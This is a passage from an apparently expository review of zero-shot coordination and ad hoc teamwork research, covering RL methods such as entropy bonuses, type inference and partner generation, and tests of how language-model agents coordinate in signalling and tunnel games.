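Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries in advance, which isn't available for a task like two different robots lifting an uneven load. Forkel and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding randomness. During training, each agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions. After training, the agent always takes the action its policy makes most probable.

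Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the weight of this bonus, above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy must also respect every symmetry of the task, because if a relabelling turned it into a different policy, that one would be an equally valid end point, and there is only one. The proof covers policies stored as a table and exact, continuous updates. They originally claimed the result for ordinary noisy training steps too, but withdrew that part after finding an error.

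The method works very well in Hanabi. With two players, its agents reached a cross-play score of 24.45, slightly above the 24.30 of the best Off-Belief Learning agents. The weight of the bonus mattered more in bigger teams. With four players, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the average cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. Designers need not agree on the exact weight, because agents trained with different weights were compatible as long as both weights were high and fairly close.

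The bonus can also destroy good solutions. In the robots' two-move task, any weight above 5 eliminates both conventions, but the robots then choose at random and average 5. Forkel and colleagues found another failure in a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier reduces the return by 8. Removing it is still the best policy for strangers, with a return of 10 − 8 = 2. But a bonus large enough to eliminate the light code also makes Bob guess so erratically that Alice can't rely on him even when he has seen the animal, so she ends the game for a return of 1. In Yokai, the difference between self-play and cross-play disappeared only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play effectively.

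### Looking at the same object

Removing arbitrary conventions isn't enough when nothing in the task distinguishes one option from another. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give strangers a way to agree on an option during the episode, modelled on how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent receives a map of what its partner's network was attending to a moment earlier. An extra training signal rewards it for attending to the objects its partner is about to attend to. The agents also train with Other-Play, so they can't rely on a fixed preference for one option.

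Benintendi and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately picks one of five cards. They succeed if they pick the same card, which happens 20% of the time by chance. Other-Play alone did no better, and neither did a large entropy bonus in cross-play. Agents with joint attention succeeded 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with partners from other runs. When the researchers removed the shared maps, the training signal or Other-Play, cross-play success fell to chance.

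The comparison favours the new method because the other agents could not see their partner's attention and so had nothing to coordinate on. Its advantage was smaller in richer tasks. In a version of Overcooked where only one cook knows the recipe, joint attention earned 132 in cross-play, against 125 for the entropy bonus and 117 for Other-Play, and the last two averages have standard errors of more than 10. The method also needs a program that identifies relevant objects during training, and partners that reveal their attention in a common format. Attention to objects could help two robots choose which box to lift, but it would not help them decide whether to lift it or step back.

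### Partners that follow another rule

All these methods assume that the stranger has used the same method. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play partner, which always pulls one of the other levers. Picking one of those other levers at random would have earned 0.11 on average.

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) measured this loss in Hanabi with 128 agents from nine training algorithms, playing 2,500 games for each pairing. They also introduced a training method, called Any-Play, in which one agent receives a secret number at the start of each practice game and its partner tries to guess the number from how it plays. Both earn a bonus for good guesses on top of the game score. The agent with the number learns many distinct styles, and its partner learns to recognise and accommodate them. Only the partner plays in the tests.

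The table shows average scores for four of the algorithms. All but Off-Belief Learning use the decoder that also predicts its own cards. The last column shows scores with partners from three algorithms that were not designed for play with strangers.

| Training method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Algorithms not meant for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-Belief Learning, level 5** | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
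| **Decoder with Other-Play** | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| **Decoder alone** | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| **Decoder with Any-Play** | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Of the nine algorithms, Off-Belief Learning scored highest when its agents were paired with each other and lowest when they were paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Other-Play agents had a large advantage when paired with each other, but it did not carry over to other partners. Any-Play did best with unfamiliar partners, but its lead was small, and it lost more than a point in self-play.

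These averages depend heavily on which agents are in the pool, and most of the agents in this one came from closely related algorithms. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, level 4 agents scored 21.78 with a partner that used colour hints to mean "play" and 14.46 with one that used rank hints. At level 2, the scores were 18.74 and 15.99. As the agents adopted the colour convention, they became better partners for agents that shared it and slightly worse for agents that didn't. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes partners from other zero-shot methods in its standard tests.

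People also bring their own habits. Fukushima and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 recorded games in which people played Hanabi with one of three hand-written programs. Two of the programs chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints without intending any particular action. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a 38–41% chance of failing with all three programs. With Outer, 34.4% of those plays failed, compared with 14.4% for the more successful of the other two. Two enthusiasts supplied over half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the same person had played with different programs. A cautious partner that means nothing beyond the literal content of its hints is therefore not automatically safe, because people may still read intentions into them.

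## How can one agent adapt to teammates it has never met?

A robot may have to lift a load with a person, a ten-year-old machine, or a machine from a firm that never joined any agreement on training. Its designers can't retrain these partners, so the robot has to adapt to them. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks they can all contribute to. They compare the situation to that of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers all want the same outcome, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them may not share a language.

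This problem is now known as ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists two more standard assumptions: the designer has no control over the teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively.

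### Competent but unknown

Stone and colleagues also require the teammates to be competent. A teammate is competent if at least one team that includes it, drawn from the pool of possible teammates, can reach a minimum expected score. A robot that always steps back is competent by this definition, because it earns 10 with another robot that steps back.

To compare two ad hoc agents, Stone and colleagues draw a competent team at random, remove one member, and let each agent take the empty place in turn. After many draws, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool. In the notation of the Dec-POMDP, an agent with policy π tries to maximise

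J_AHT(π) = E_π′∼𝒫[ J(π, π′) ],

where 𝒫 is a probability distribution over the teammates' policies π′. The result depends heavily on 𝒫. A robot that always lifts averages 9 if nine in ten teammates always lift and the rest always step back, but only 1 if the proportions are reversed.

Zero-shot coordination requires a training rule that works when every designer adopts it. In ad hoc teamwork, a single agent must do well with partners whose designers may not have adopted any such rule, but it usually has some time to watch its partner and adjust.

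### Inferring a teammate's type

The oldest approach treats the teammate as one of several known types, each a complete policy. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a general version.

1. The designer lists possible types, based on expert knowledge, the rules of the task or records of past behaviour.
2. The agent gives each type θ a prior probability P(θ).
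3. Whenever the teammate acts, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, according to how likely each type was to take that action.
4. For each of its own possible actions, the agent calculates the expected return, weighting the types by their current probabilities.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected return.

After a history H of *t* actions, the probability of a type is therefore

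P(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) · Πₖ₌₁ᵗ π(aₖ | Hₖ, θ),

where aₖ is the teammate's *k*-th action and Hₖ is what had happened before it.

Suppose a robot meets a new partner for a series of lifts. The load shifts left each time, and both robots know it. The robot considers two types of partner equally likely. The first type steps back with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.2. If the partner steps back on the first lift, the probability that it is the first type rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82.

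| Partner's moves so far | Probability of first type | Chance partner steps back next | Payoff from stepping back | Payoff from lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| **One step back** | 0.82 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| **Two steps back** | 0.95 | 0.87 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| **One lift** | 0.11 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The robot's best response is to step back on the first lift, and to keep stepping back after seeing its partner step back once or twice. If the partner lifts the first time, the robot's best response becomes lifting. Averaged over both partner types, the robot expects 5.5 from the first lift and 7.5 from the second. It would expect 8.5 if it knew the partner's type, so a single observation provides two-thirds of the possible gain.

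In longer tasks, the agent in Albrecht and colleagues' version also considers what each action would reveal about the teammate. It will accept a lower immediate payoff if it expects the information to bring a larger gain later. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, actions and states, so practical programs look only a few steps ahead or sample possible futures.

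Albrecht and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions of future play become as accurate as one likes if the teammate's type never changes, the true type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above 0.

### When the true type is not on the list

Suppose the new partner alternates, stepping back on the first lift, lifting on the second, and so on. The robot still considers only its two types. It succeeds on the first lift, then fails on the next eight, because each move it sees leads it to choose the wrong response to the next one. From the tenth lift on, it always lifts and succeeds half the time. It also becomes almost certain that its partner is the second type, because that type explains the partner's moves better than the first, though both are wrong. A robot that had "alternates" on its list could have succeeded nearly every time.

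The robot could notice the problem by checking its favoured type against the record. The second type steps back 20% of the time, so it has about a 0.3% chance of doing so at least 10 times in 20 lifts. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automated statistical test of this kind that runs during the interaction. Such a test reveals that the list is wrong but doesn't supply the missing type.

The robot can be slow to adapt when a partner changes, even if both of the partner's behaviours are on its list. Suppose the partner steps back 20 times in a row, then receives a software update and always lifts. Each step back multiplied the odds of the first type by 4.5, and each lift divides them by 8, so the robot would fail 15 times before it switched to lifting.

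Albrecht and colleagues examine an alternative that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This can follow a partner that switches between types, but it can settle on the wrong answer when the partner never switches. If one type always steps back and another does so half the time, then after *n* steps back the sums are *n* and *n*/2, so the probability of the first type stays at 2/3. Multiplying would raise it to 0.999 after ten observations.

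An agent can also keep revising its model of a teammate. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give household agents small decision trees that predict what each teammate will do. The trees are initially built from 1,000 examples of behaviour. If the predictions keep failing, the agent switches to another model or revises the current one.

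### Learned partner models

A person might cook soup in too many ways to list, so learned partner models use a neural network instead of a list, summarising the teammate's behaviour as a set of numbers. The agent's policy takes this summary as an extra input, so it can respond to teammates whose behaviour falls between the types it has met.

One such method, LIAM, trains the network to predict what the teammate currently sees and does, using only the agent's own observations and actions. The training program runs both agents, so it can supply the correct answers during training, and the agent doesn't need them afterwards. MeLIBA instead uses meta-learning: the agent practises adapting to many partners and learns to use the interaction so far to infer what distinguishes the current one.

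An ordinary policy network with memory may learn to do the same thing without a separate partner model, because training already rewards recognising the teammate if that raises the return.

### Generating teammates for practice

All these agents need teammates to practise with, and an agent trained only with partners that lift gets no practice with partners that do anything else. Researchers therefore generate teammates automatically, using methods that differ mainly in which aspects of the teammates they vary.

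| Method | What varies between teammates | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | Random seed and skill | Saves self-play agents from several runs at several stages of training |
| **BRDiv** | The response each teammate requires | Rewards teammates for doing well with their own best response and badly with the others' |
| **CoMeDi** | Convention | Trains teammates one at a time to do well with themselves but badly with earlier ones |
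| **ROTATE** | The weakness each teammate exposes | Alternates between finding teammates the agent handles badly and training the agent with them |

Rewarding teammates for failing with strangers can teach them to fail deliberately. For example, a robot could learn to recognise when it isn't working with its usual partner and drop the load on purpose. An agent practising with that robot would learn nothing about cooperation. CoMeDi counters this by also starting teammates in situations that arise when two conventions mix, and rewarding them for cooperating from there.

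ROTATE looks for teammates with high cooperative regret, the gap between what a best response would earn with them and what the current agent earns:

J(BR(π′), π′) − J(π, π′).

If the current agent always steps back, a teammate that always lifts has a regret of 10 − 0 = 10. A teammate that moves at random has a regret of 5 − 5 = 0, because no partner could do better with that teammate. Regret is therefore higher for teammates from which the agent can learn something.

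### A controlled comparison

Researchers had tested these methods with different teammates and different amounts of tuning, which made their results hard to compare. *JaxAHT* (September 2026) compared them on five tasks: two sizes of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. In the foraging game, each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level.

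The test teammates, which no agent had met in training, included hand-written programs, trained agents, and policies derived from records of human play. For nearly every combination of method and task, the researchers tried 140 settings and chose the best using teammates that appeared in neither training nor testing. They also kept the amount of training fixed.

Each agent's score was its return with a teammate divided by the return of the best response to that teammate. For example, an average return of 5 scores 100% with a partner that moves at random, but 50% with one that always lifts.

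The best response usually has to be estimated. The researchers trained one agent with each teammate alone, then used the highest return that any of these agents achieved with a given teammate as the estimate for that teammate. Some ad hoc agents later beat these estimates, probably because practice with many partners had taught them skills that are hard to learn from one. The researchers raised the estimates to match, but the true maximum could be higher still, so the percentages may overstate the agents' performance.

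ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest ways of generating teammates, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play is the simplest of the three and dates from 2021, so some of the progress reported since then may have come from uneven tuning. The test set included teammates made with BRDiv and CoMeDi, which could have favoured agents that had trained with similar teammates.

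The results for partner models varied by task. The comparison was with PPO, using a network with memory but no explicit partner model.

| Task | Effect of an explicit partner model |
|---|---|
| **Foraging, both sizes** | Little or none |
| **Overcooked** | MeLIBA did much better than PPO; LIAM did better in one of the two kitchens |
| **Small Hanabi** | LIAM and MeLIBA both did markedly worse than PPO |

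The researchers hypothesize that roles explain the difference. Overcooked requires complementary roles, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to another, and so many different responses may be hard to represent in an ordinary network. In the other tasks, the network's memory may be enough, in which case training a partner model adds a second objective that can interfere with earning reward.

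This fits the results, but the tasks differ in more than roles. Hanabi players also can't see their own cards, so predicting what a partner sees means predicting those cards. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same kitchen, one that forces the cooks into separate roles and one that doesn't.

### Teammates with other goals

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) suggests that a partner model helps when the agent can't directly see something it needs to know about its partner. The study used a foraging game where one teammate might collect apples while the other wants only plums. Unlike in a Dec-POMDP, teammates may not share a single reward, so the agent must decide whether to cooperate at all.

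In a simpler game from the same paper, an agent earns 1 if it meets its teammate at a corner they both value, or 0.2 for going to the centre alone. It should head for the corner if its teammate is more than 20% likely to join it there. When the two agents valued different corners, agents trained with PPO chose the centre less than 30% of the time, although no teammate was going to join them at their corner.

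Taylor-Davies and colleagues separate the choice of goal from the skill of reaching it. Their agent first learns by imitation how to pursue each goal, since an apple-picker and a plum-picker move in much the same way. It then learns by reinforcement which goal to choose with each teammate. In the foraging game, it pursued goals that were both rewarding and achievable more than 90% of the time. But it worked alone too often when cooperation would have brought a higher reward, and did so slightly more often than the agents it was compared with.

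In foraging, adding a model that predicted the teammate's actions helped more when the agent had less information about its teammate's goals. The model raised returns by 5.5% when the agent saw a clear signal of those goals, by 95.2% when the signal was noisiest, and by 142.6% when there was no signal.

A similar pattern appears when the partner is out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a cooking game where each agent sees only a small area around itself. Their agent estimates where a hidden partner is and what it is likely to do. It also practises with artificial partners from a generator that learned from both cooks' views. In the most open kitchen, a standard method scored 163. The new generator alone raised the score to 182, the two estimates alone raised it to 183, and the generator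 and estimates together raised it to 249.

The beliefs helped most with partners that spent the most time out of view. But in a kitchen that forces the cooks into separate areas, the full method scored 25 and the best older method scored 24, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers also asked 66 people to play with three agents in random order. People scored highest with the new agent and ranked it first most often.

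### Choosing among specialists

A single policy that must suit every partner may be a compromise that suits none of them very well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob scores 1 for guessing the number correctly, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for passing. He then learns the number.

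If Alice always uses a different letter for each of the four numbers, there are 24 possible codes. Bob should pass when a letter is new, because a blind guess loses 0.5 points on average. Once he knows what three letters mean, he can deduce the fourth. With this strategy, he can expect about 13 points in total. But a single agent trained with all of its partners struggled to adapt this way as the number of partners grew.

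Ni and colleagues instead train several specialists. They first measure how similar two pairs of partners, A and B, are by how well their members work when swapped:

s(A, B) = [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)] / [J(π_A¹, π_A²) + J(π_B¹, π_B²)].

A pair of robots that lifts and a pair that steps back have a similarity of (0 + 0)/(10 + 10) = 0, while two pairs that both lift have a similarity of 1. A clustering program groups similar partners, and each group gets a specialist trained as a best response to it.

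During play, the agent has to work out which group its partner resembles. It does this using theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Here that means predicting intentions such as "pick up an onion". One network learned to make these predictions from all the partners, and each of the others learned from a single group. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's.

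This agent did at least as well as a single best-response agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. It also had a higher average return than an agent that chose specialists by Bayesian updating, as in the robot example. Yet the Bayesian agent more often chose the same action as the partner's original teammate, so cooperation takes more than recognising the "correct" action. Both approaches still depend on the training partners, because a newcomer that fits no group gets the specialist for the nearest group.

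### Partners that can be led

All the agents described so far try to follow their partners. Stone and colleagues point out that a good teammate may also need to teach. In their example, a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers and share all the payoffs. The teacher knows every lever's payoffs. The learner can't reach the best lever, and it always pulls whichever one has the highest average payoff so far.

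Suppose the teacher's own lever always gives a reward of 8. One of the learner's levers always gives 3, and the other gives 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The learner has tried each once, got nothing from the better lever, and so sticks with the 3. If the teacher pulls the better lever, it gives up 8 for an average of 6. But the pull has a 60% chance of giving 10, which would raise the average the learner has seen from that lever to 5 and make it switch. The learner would then average 6 per turn instead of 3. With one learner turn left, the expected gain from teaching is 1.8, less than the 2 the teacher gives up. With two turns left, the expected gain is 3.6, so teaching is worthwhile.

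The lifting robots can face a similar choice. Suppose lifting together earns 10 and stepping back together earns 6, and the new partner steps back. It may be unable to do anything else, or it may be willing to follow. The robot can find out by lifting once, which costs it 6 because the moves don't match. If the partner is willing to follow with probability *q*, and *n* lifts remain including the test, the test pays off when

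4*q*(*n* − 1) > 6.

With ten lifts left, *q* needs to be above 1/6. With one lift left, the test never pays.

An agent that has only practised with inflexible partners has no reason to learn such tests. Sriraman and colleagues therefore add practice partners that can follow some conventions but not others. Their method, ConventionPlay, first trains partners with one fixed convention each, then trains adaptive partners that each learn to work with only some of those conventions, and finally trains the agent with both kinds. To do well, the agent has to find the best convention that its current partner can follow.

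The table shows normalised returns when every convention had a different value. The "best other" column gives the highest score among the seven other training set-ups that Sriraman and colleagues compared.

| Task | Partners | Best other | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching actions over 20 rounds** | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| | Adaptive | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| **Meeting at one of six landmarks** | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
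| | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| **Building an object with tools** | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game, most of the other agents adopted a fixed partner's convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents tested the partner for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues estimate that this testing reduced performance by 0–5% with fixed partners, but in one variant of the building task, ConventionPlay trailed the best other method by 7 points. When all conventions were equally good, testing brought no consistent benefit.

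These adaptive test partners were made the same way as the practice partners, which gave ConventionPlay an advantage. But it also did better with hand-written adaptive partners, such as one that copies its partner's last action only if it can perform that action itself.

### The price of early mistakes

Every method in this section needs evidence about the teammate, but the agent has to act before it has any. Ni and colleagues' agent starts each game with a randomly chosen specialist. In a kitchen, a few wasted seconds matter little. If two robots get only one attempt at a lift, the expected payoff in the two-type example stays at 5.5 however good the inference is.

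Early mistakes can also change how a partner behaves. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a teammate cooperates as long as the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent fails to cooperate, the teammate may stop cooperating forever, with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. The agent can learn more about the teammate's type only by failing to cooperate, which has a 30% chance, on average, of ending the teammate's cooperation permanently. The agent does better to keep cooperating, and while it does, it can predict the teammate's behaviour without knowing its type.

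A safe action lets an agent gather evidence with less risk. Suppose matching moves earn 2, mismatched moves lose 2, and setting the load down earns 1 whatever the partner does. With the same two partner types as before, stepping back on the first attempt is worth only 0.2, so the robot sets the load down and watches. If the partner steps back, stepping back next time is worth 1.09, so the robot does that. If the partner lifts, the robot must see it lift a second time before lifting is worth more than 1. This works only if the partner shows its usual behaviour while the robot is setting the load down.

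### When both partners adapt

The guarantee for type inference assumes that the true type is on the list. If the partner is also learning, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the agent, which depend on what the agent has done. A complete list would then need types that model the agent, including the agent's model of them.

Suppose two robots both use type inference. Each assigns equal probability to two types of partner: one that steps back 90% of the time and one that lifts 90% of the time. When the evidence favors neither type, a robot repeats its own last move. On the first lift, robot 1 happens to step back and robot 2 to lift.

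| Lift | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | What each concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Steps back | Lifts | The other probably prefers the move it just made. |
| **2** | Lifts | Steps back | The evidence is balanced again. |
| **3** | Lifts | Steps back | The other probably prefers the move it just made. |
| **4** | Steps back | Lifts | The evidence is balanced again. |

The fifth lift repeats the first, so the robots never succeed. Either robot would have coordinated easily with a partner that never adapted. If both broke ties at random instead, they would have an even chance of matching whenever the evidence was balanced, and once they matched, they would keep matching.

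Adaptive agents can also get stuck waiting for each other. In the building task, Sriraman and colleagues saw pairs in which each agent repeated non-committal actions while it waited for the other to commit to a plan, and neither did. This helps explain why the other methods scored low with adaptive partners in that task. An agent trained to test its partner makes the first move, and an adaptive partner can then follow. Two such agents might still test each other at the same time, and none of Sriraman and colleagues' three groups of test partners included an agent trained this way.

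## Do language model agents given the same text coordinate?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs practice partners before it can work with an unfamiliar one, whereas a language model can start from a written description of the task. Models from rival companies can start from the same description. If it includes the rules, the payoffs and the fact that the partner is unfamiliar, each agent has enough information to work out a plan that any sensible partner could follow.

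In November 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reported tests of whether models find such plans. Text agents read the description and chose one action at a time. Code agents read it and wrote a program for both players, and the researchers paired the first player from one program with the second player from another. In the prompts, the researchers explained how the test worked and asked for play that would suit independently built partners.

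### One light, two natural meanings

Much of the study uses the cat-and-dog game from the work on Off-Belief Learning. Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light, which carries no penalty, or remove the wall between them for a penalty of 5. A correct guess by Bob earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also end the game, and Bob can decline to guess, for a small reward.

Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability *r*. Using the light then earns 10*r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 20*r* − 10 on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob who reports the animal he sees, so the light is better only if *r* is above 3/4. Between strangers, "on" is equally likely to mean either animal, so *r* is 1/2 and the light earns 0 on average, or 0.5 if Bob declines to guess.

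In one recorded game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall would secure 5. It then chose "light on" for cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2 treated a lit bulb as a warning and called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Its reasoning did not mention the option of declining to guess, and the game failed.

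Both models had read the same text and knew that the light was on. But the rules don't connect the light to an animal, so the models could only infer its meaning, and they inferred opposite things. This was a difference of interpretation, unlike the failed lift, where both robots drew the same conclusion from the message. The models' policies still mattered, because either model could have avoided the loss by choosing its safe action.

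A failure in a small version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks, was different because the hint had literal content. A yellow 1 had already been played. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which was now useless, and a newly drawn red 1 that it could play. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that identified all of GPT-5.2's 1s. GPT-5.2 already knew that the older card was a 1, so Gemini expected it to see that the hint was about the new one. But GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner hints only at cards worth playing, a convention that human players call the Good Touch Principle. It played the older card, and the team lost its only life and scored 0. Both models knew that the two cards were 1s, but only GPT-5.2 took the hint to mean that either could be played.

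The researchers traced most of the Hanabi failures to mismatched assumptions like this one. The agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that agents trained with Forkel and colleagues' entropy bonus reach in the same game.

### A disagreement with nothing to interpret

Another task has no messages. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but one tile in the middle has room for only one of them. The team loses a point each turn. The researchers compare the task to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

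Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. Either program gets both agents through the narrow tile in six turns when it controls both. If GPT-5.2's program controls the agent heading right and Claude's controls the other, both agents try to enter the tile and neither moves. If the programs trade places, both agents wait.

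This closely resembles the lifting robots' problem. The agents share a task description and a goal, and they agree that one of them must yield, but their policies are incompatible. Programs written by the same model could also clash. When a single Claude program controlled both agents, the average score was −5. When each agent ran a separately written Claude program, two of the three pairings failed and the average fell to −68.

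Both programs' explanations described their rule as one that others would also adopt. This confidence is misplaced when swapping left and right would produce an equally good rule.

### Names can help or mislead

Shared text does give agents names for things, which most agents trained by reinforcement learning lack. The study uses two versions of a game called Tiny Hanabi to show how much depends on the names. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player takes action A, B or C, and the second sees the action and responds. In the symmetric version, the first player can show its card by playing A or C, and the players can earn 10 whichever action stands for whichever card. Playing B and getting B in reply earns a safe 8.

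A method that ignores names can do no better than the safe score of 8. Code agents usually did better, because they matched A with 1 and C with 2. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 together.

In the original version, only the reverse code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Programs from different models averaged only 6.48, even though having a single best joint policy should make coordination easier. Some followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. In a related game, agents could agree on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff.

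Even agents that look for an order in the names may find different orders. In the cat-and-dog game, some programs put "on" before "off" and matched "on" with cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "off" with cat. Translation can also reverse the alphabetical order, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The wording also changed how often text agents played safe. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game at once. The payoffs were the same in every version, so an agent reasoning from them alone would not have changed its play.

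Names help most when they identify a single answer. In a game where one player shows a card to tell the other which card to pick, text agents performed about as well as people. They used ordinary conversational habits, such as showing the most similar card when they had no exact match. Their occasional failures came from overly clever reasoning. In one, the first player showed the exact card it meant, but GPT-5.4 picked a different one because it had worked out a code that could in theory distinguish more cards.

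### More reasoning and a familiar partner

More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score in the cat-and-dog game from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, also scored highest at low effort, but the differences were within the margin of error. When reasoning for longer, a model more often invented a shared convention for the light, which had no agreed meaning, and assumed that its partner would follow it.

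Three newer models changed in the opposite direction. When playing Alice, each one either removed the wall or relied on the light, and the table shows how often it removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |

General ability doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, far more often than its successor GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think almost always removed it, and when playing Bob, they declined to guess if they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a far larger relative of Qwen3-14B, turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing about the animal from the light.

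The researchers also told models that their partner was an identical copy. This could have helped, because a model that always regards "on" as the natural sign for cat can safely use the light with its copy and earn 10. Gemini 3 Pro already did this without being told that its partner was a copy.

For other models, the information backfired. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing it more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog to about half the time. As Bob, the models also guessed more often instead of declining. They behaved as if a copy must share their convention, even though they had no consistent one. One reason may be that Alice and Bob face different questions, so a model can lean toward "on" when deciding what to do with a switch and toward "dog" when interpreting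 a lit bulb.

### Writing the principle down

Designers of trained agents can agree on a training rule such as Other-Play. The equivalent for language models is a short text that every developer adds to the prompt, which the researchers call a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written version tells an agent to reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, and suggests two checks:

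1. Could an equivalent signalling convention replace the one in the plan?
2. If the players are in symmetrical positions, could they swap the roles that the plan gives them?

The checks are a verbal version of the test that Other-Play performs by relabelling the game. The convention "light on means cat" fails the first check because "light on means dog" would work equally well. Removing the wall passes both checks.

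The researchers tried the text on nine tasks with Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. To limit costs, they paired each model only with itself. The table shows the percentage of games that failed, first without the principles and then with them.

| Task | What the pair must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and dog** | Avoid an arbitrary signal | 53 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| **Repeated signalling** | Build a code over ten rounds | 4 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
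| **Repeated signalling, scrambled** | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8 → 4 | 14 → 2 |
| **Tiny Hanabi** | Find the one best code | 23 → 5 | 10 → 18 |
| **Symmetric Tiny Hanabi** | Share one of two equal codes or play safe | 21 → 3 | 20 → 13 |
| **Brittle bridge** | Avoid crossing at the same time | 14 → 30 | 10 → 10 |
| **Narrow tunnel** | Let one agent through first | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
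| **Payoff grid** | Agree on one of many good cells | 34 → 3 | 22 → 16 |
| **Scrambled levers** | Match levers that each agent numbers differently | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Failures became rarer in six tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

However, the failure rates overstate the benefit of the principles, because an agent can avoid failure by never trying for a high score. In repeated signalling, revealing the answer every round earns a safe 50 points, and the researchers counted a game as failed only if it earned 49.5 or less. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principles and exactly 50 with them. GPT-5.2 fell from 82.7 to 50. GPT-5.2's average score fell in six of the nine tasks, though some of the changes were small.

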